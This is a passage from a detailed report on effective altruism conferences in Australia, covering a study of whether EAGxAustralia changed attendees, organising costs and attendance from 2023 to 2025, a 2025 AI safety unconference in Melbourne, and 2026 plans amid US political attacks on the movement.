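Another criticism was that the groups were too different to compare. Before the conference, attendees had been to 5.7 EA events in six months, against 3.1 for the others, and had 12.9 EA friends, against 4.9. The reply was that the method doesn't need the groups to start at the same level, only to be on the same trend. This is correct, but their trends may have differed. People often go to a conference when they are unusually enthusiastic, and some of that enthusiasm would normally fade. If the conference stopped it from fading, the attendees would look unchanged and the study would miss a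 real benefit. The reply acknowledged this as the biggest weakness in the analysis.

Ollie Base, who works on events at CEA, welcomed the study and called the null result useful. He accepted that it was evidence against his team's occasional claim that the events change attitudes and behaviour. But he did not expect it to alter CEA's view of why the conferences matter. CEA mainly hopes people will find new jobs, projects and collaborators, and thinks much of the value comes from a few cases.

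If one attendee in ten made a major career change, that would be only about four of the 38 people who answered both surveys, and the questions might have missed even those four. One commenter had gone from donating half of his income to leading a biosecurity team, which he considered far more useful, but by most of the study's measures he was already fully involved in EA before the switch. Another said that her first EAGx had changed the course of her career and that a later conference had mattered much less. Elliot Teperman gave a similar account of going to a Melbourne conference on a whim in 2015. Fodor and Tidmarsh didn't ask whether people were attending for the first time.

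CEA's explanation is plausible but convenient, because almost no survey of this size could provide evidence against it. People with dramatic stories are the most likely to tell them, and some would have changed careers anyway. The study weakens the case that the conferences make the typical attendee more active or more generous. It provides less evidence on whether EA changes minds over a longer period. In the movement's own 2019 survey, 42% of respondents said they had changed their main cause since getting involved, and many people at EAGxAustralia had presumably done so before they arrived.

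Fodor and Tidmarsh suggested a better test for larger conferences, which would admit a random half of about sixty borderline applicants and survey all of them six months later. One attendee objected that borderline applicants are probably not the people who benefit most, and that rejection might push some of them away from the movement. A gentler option, also raised in the discussion, is to follow people who were accepted but couldn't come. Melbourne had too few of them in 2023, so CEA would have to combine data from several years of conferences around the world.

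## The Melbourne conferences of 2025 and 2026

Until 2023, a series of ad hoc committees ran the Australian conference. Effective Altruism Australia (EAA) took it over in 2024 and assigned it to a team of four led by Bridget Loughhead and Tom Hutton. Their first conference was in Sydney on 22–24 November 2024. Loughhead and Hutton stayed on to run the 2025 conference in Melbourne with a team of six.

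Having a permanent owner helped with practical things. The old committees could hand on slide clickers and cables, but more expensive equipment belonged to nobody and could easily have got lost between conferences. EAA bought a badge printer in 2024. In 2025 it bought three laptops for displaying slides, because borrowed ones had caused trouble the year before. They cost about as much as hiring equipment for one weekend. EAA can also claim back GST, Australia's 10% sales tax, on most of what it spends on the event. Hutton and Loughhead write in *EAGxAustralasia 2025 retrospective* that hiring, files and finances have also become more consistent.

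The table compares the last committee-run conference with the first two under EAA. The costs exclude travel support.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Melbourne | Sydney | Melbourne |
| Attendees | 279 | 259 | 242 |
| Organisers | 23 | 4 | 6 |
| Organiser hours | 2,440 | about 1,450 | about 1,580 |
| Hours per attendee | 8.7 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| Cost per attendee | A$577 | A$655 | A$683 |

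The new team needed about 40% fewer hours for the 2024 conference than the 2023 conference had taken, and about 35% fewer for the 2025 conference. Some of the reduction probably came from having fewer people to coordinate. But Hutton did about 540 of the 1,580 hours in 2025, so losing one experienced organiser would hurt more than when 23 people shared the work.

Cost per attendee went up, though the two reported figures for 2024 differ. The 2023 figure agrees with *Report and data for EAGxAustralia 2023*, where spending of about A$160,000 for 279 people comes to A$573 each. For 2024, Loughhead, Hutton and colleagues first reported A$749.50, and the later figure of A$655 allows for the GST refund. The refund can't explain the whole difference, because a 10% tax makes up one-eleventh of a bill, and claiming all of it back would have brought A$749.50 down only to about A$681. The first report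 used spending up to 9 December 2024, about two weeks after the conference, and the final costs may have been lower than the team expected.

The figures for 2024 and 2025 also seem to include the organisers' pay. At A$749.50 each, 259 people would have cost about A$194,000, but the team spent only about A$128,500 on the event itself. The difference works out to about A$45 for each hour they worked, a believable wage. It is unclear whether the 2023 total included any pay, so the comparison with that year may be unfair to EAA.

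The simplest explanation for the rise is that fewer people came. Multiplying the cost per attendee by attendance gives total spending of about A$161,000 for 2023, A$170,000 for 2024 and A$165,000 for 2025. Spending hardly changed, while attendance fell by 13%.

The reasons attendance fell are less clear. The team had hoped for 300 people in 2024 and advertised for more than 300 in 2025. In 2025 applications closed early by accident and stayed closed until late that evening because the staff who ran the website were in a distant time zone. Another fault stopped people registering in the last few days. The organisers were also cautious about advertising, since they select attendees and did not want to turn down large numbers of applicants. A LinkedIn campaign brought in seven people who would not otherwise have come, at about A$160 each, well below the A$683 the conference spent per attendee.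 The organisers expect to advertise slightly more widely in future.

A first conference may change people more than later ones do, so the number of newcomers matters. In the 2024 feedback survey by Loughhead and colleagues, 26% of the 127 respondents were attending for the first time. If the same share held for all 259 attendees, about 67 were new. Hutton and Loughhead are still unsure how strict admissions should be. Several people who were new to effective altruism had a very good time in 2025, but at least one attendee was out of their depth.

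### EAGxAustralasia 2025

The 2025 conference took place on 28–30 November at Melbourne Connect in Carlton, just north of the city centre. Earlier conferences had opened on the Friday night with a public keynote, but few members of the public came, and the organisers found it hard to choose a talk that would suit both beginners and experienced people with different interests.

In 2025 the organisers held an organisation fair instead. Each organisation had 30 to 45 seconds on stage to explain what it did and why people might want to talk to it, before everyone went into the fair together. Attendees could also spend the evening in one-to-one meetings or speed networking. The organisers thought the fair went very well, and it suits CEA's emphasis on new jobs and collaborators. However, the conference lost its only session for people who had not applied.

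EAGxAustralasia 2025 advertised talks on subjects including global health, AI safety and animal welfare. The detailed programme was in the conference app, and it is unclear which AI safety sessions took place or which AI safety organisations had stalls at the fair. The organisers chose to run fewer, better sessions rather than try to cover every cause area at every level of experience.

When asked in the feedback survey whether any sessions had been particularly good, attendees mentioned six most often. Two were about working life: Patrick Gruban's workshop on changing careers and Michael Noetel's on mental health in the movement. In the other four sessions, Alex Catalán Flores spoke about why effort does more than intellect to increase impact, Kat Dekker explained how to run a business that donates to effective charities, Terrence Wood asked whether aid to the Pacific helps, and Luke Freeman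 ran a workshop on policy advocacy.

Judging by their titles, none of the six sessions was about AI safety or animals, and only Wood's talk was plainly about one cause area. The others were mostly about how to do useful work, which concerns people in any cause, so they may have had bigger audiences. People who liked the AI sessions could also have split their praise among several of them, since attendees mentioned 18 sessions at least twice and almost every talk and workshop at least once. Freeman's workshop might have covered AI policy, as the letter-writing evening at the University of Melbourne had done that May.

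The organisers have better evidence of people's interests from the buddy programme, which paired less experienced attendees with more experienced ones. A third of registrants joined, and the organisers asked each of them which cause areas they cared about most. Counting those answers every year would give a rough measure of whether attention was moving towards AI, at least among people who wanted a buddy.

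### The AI Safety Unconference Melbourne 2025

A separate group of organisers planned an AI safety unconference in the same building for Friday 28 November, from 9:30 am to 3:30 pm, so it would finish before the conference opened. Kerrison's *Apply to AISUM, the AI Safety Unconference in Melbourne* invited researchers and practitioners who already knew the basics and were either working in AI safety or moving into it.

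AISUM25 had about 50 places. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* warned that there would be little introductory material and suggested other resources for beginners. The organisers worked unpaid and expected to charge about A$50 for a standard ticket, to cover part of the venue and food costs. The advocacy organisation Good Ancestors Policy was the fiscal sponsor, which usually means handling a project's money on its behalf.

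The day was to begin with two short talks to give everyone the same background. Tania Sadhani would cover technical developments and what AI systems could now do, and Emily Grundy would cover governance and policy. Attendees would then choose the sessions by vote, as in 2023. AISUM25's *The AI Safety Unconference, Melbourne 2025* allowed for three slots and a possible fourth, depending on the vote.

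The plans dealt with some of the problems of the 2023 unconference. The 2025 event was to last an hour longer and open with prepared talks, and Kerrison told applicants that buying a ticket confirmed their commitment to take part. The organisers do not seem to have published a report, so it is unclear how many people came or what resulted from the day.

A separate event could weaken the general conference by drawing AI specialists away. A researcher who has spent Friday discussing alignment with 50 colleagues may see little reason to stay for a weekend of talks on careers and foreign aid. Fifty people would be about a fifth of the conference's attendance. Their absence would matter most to newcomers curious about AI, because the unconference was not meant for beginners and the weekend was the newcomers' chance to meet the specialists.

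The timing suggests that the organisers wanted people to attend both events. *AI Safety Unconference*, the notice for the 2023 unconference, described it as "sparked by the return of EAGx Australia to Melbourne". Anyone travelling from another city could attend both for one fare, and the main conference offered travel support. But the 2025 timetable suggested going on to EAGxAustralasia "for those attending", so the organisers seem to have expected some people to go home.

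The pairing probably brings in more specialists from outside Melbourne than it draws away, since they have to make the trip anyway. Local specialists could more easily come for the Friday alone. The two teams could check this by comparing their attendance lists and asking attendees whether they would have come to one event without the other. Hutton and Loughhead's team made a similar estimate for its LinkedIn campaign.

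People interested in AI safety can also meet without an EA conference nearby. Gradient Institute's *Australian AI Safety Forum 2026* invited researchers, government, industry and civil society to a national meeting at the University of Sydney on 7–8 July 2026, following one in 2024. In *Takeaways from the Australian AI Safety Forum*, a software engineer enthusiastic about using AI in business describes going there to learn about the risks. Someone like that might never apply to an EA conference. By then Australia was setting up an AI safety institute, which the Australians for AI Safety campaign had asked for before the 2025 election, though it is unclear how much the campaign influenced the decision.

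AI Safety Australia & New Zealand also planned an unconference afternoon, with sessions led by participants, for its 2026 conference in Christchurch.

### EAGxAustralasia 2026 and the dispute over AI

*EAGxAustralasia 2026*, an announcement, is the only available source on the 2026 conference. It gives the dates as 27–29 November, again at Melbourne Connect, and describes the event as "the biggest one yet", with more than 300 people expected. As of 5 December 2026, it is unclear whether the conference went ahead as announced, how many people came, what its AI sessions were, or whether an AI safety event accompanied it. The conference was due to end only six days earlier, so the lack of a report does not suggest that anything went wrong.

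The target of 300 is optimistic, since the organisers missed it by 41 people in 2024 and by 58 in 2025, though any total above 279 would still exceed attendance at the 2023 conference. The announcement refers to "pressing global challenges" but, unlike the 2025 page, does not mention AI safety. This is weak evidence of a change in emphasis, because the announcement was written before applications opened, when the organisers had probably not settled the programme.

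The conference was due to open during a public dispute in the United States about effective altruism and AI. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the US Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September, after several AI leaders had called for slower development. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused organisations linked to the movement of pushing for regulation that could make the country less competitive. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the attacks as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to new laws. The movement was also criticised from the left, in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026), which considered its other excesses far worse than its warnings about AI. In *Under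 fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (eNCA, 2026), Zachary Robinson, the head of CEA, agreed that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis but thought it "false to say EA is AI safety", because global health had received much more money for many years. Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement had no leader or spokesperson, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Robinson's point about money would be weaker in Australia, where tax law favours donations to global health over donations to AI safety. It is unclear whether any Australian group replied to the attacks.
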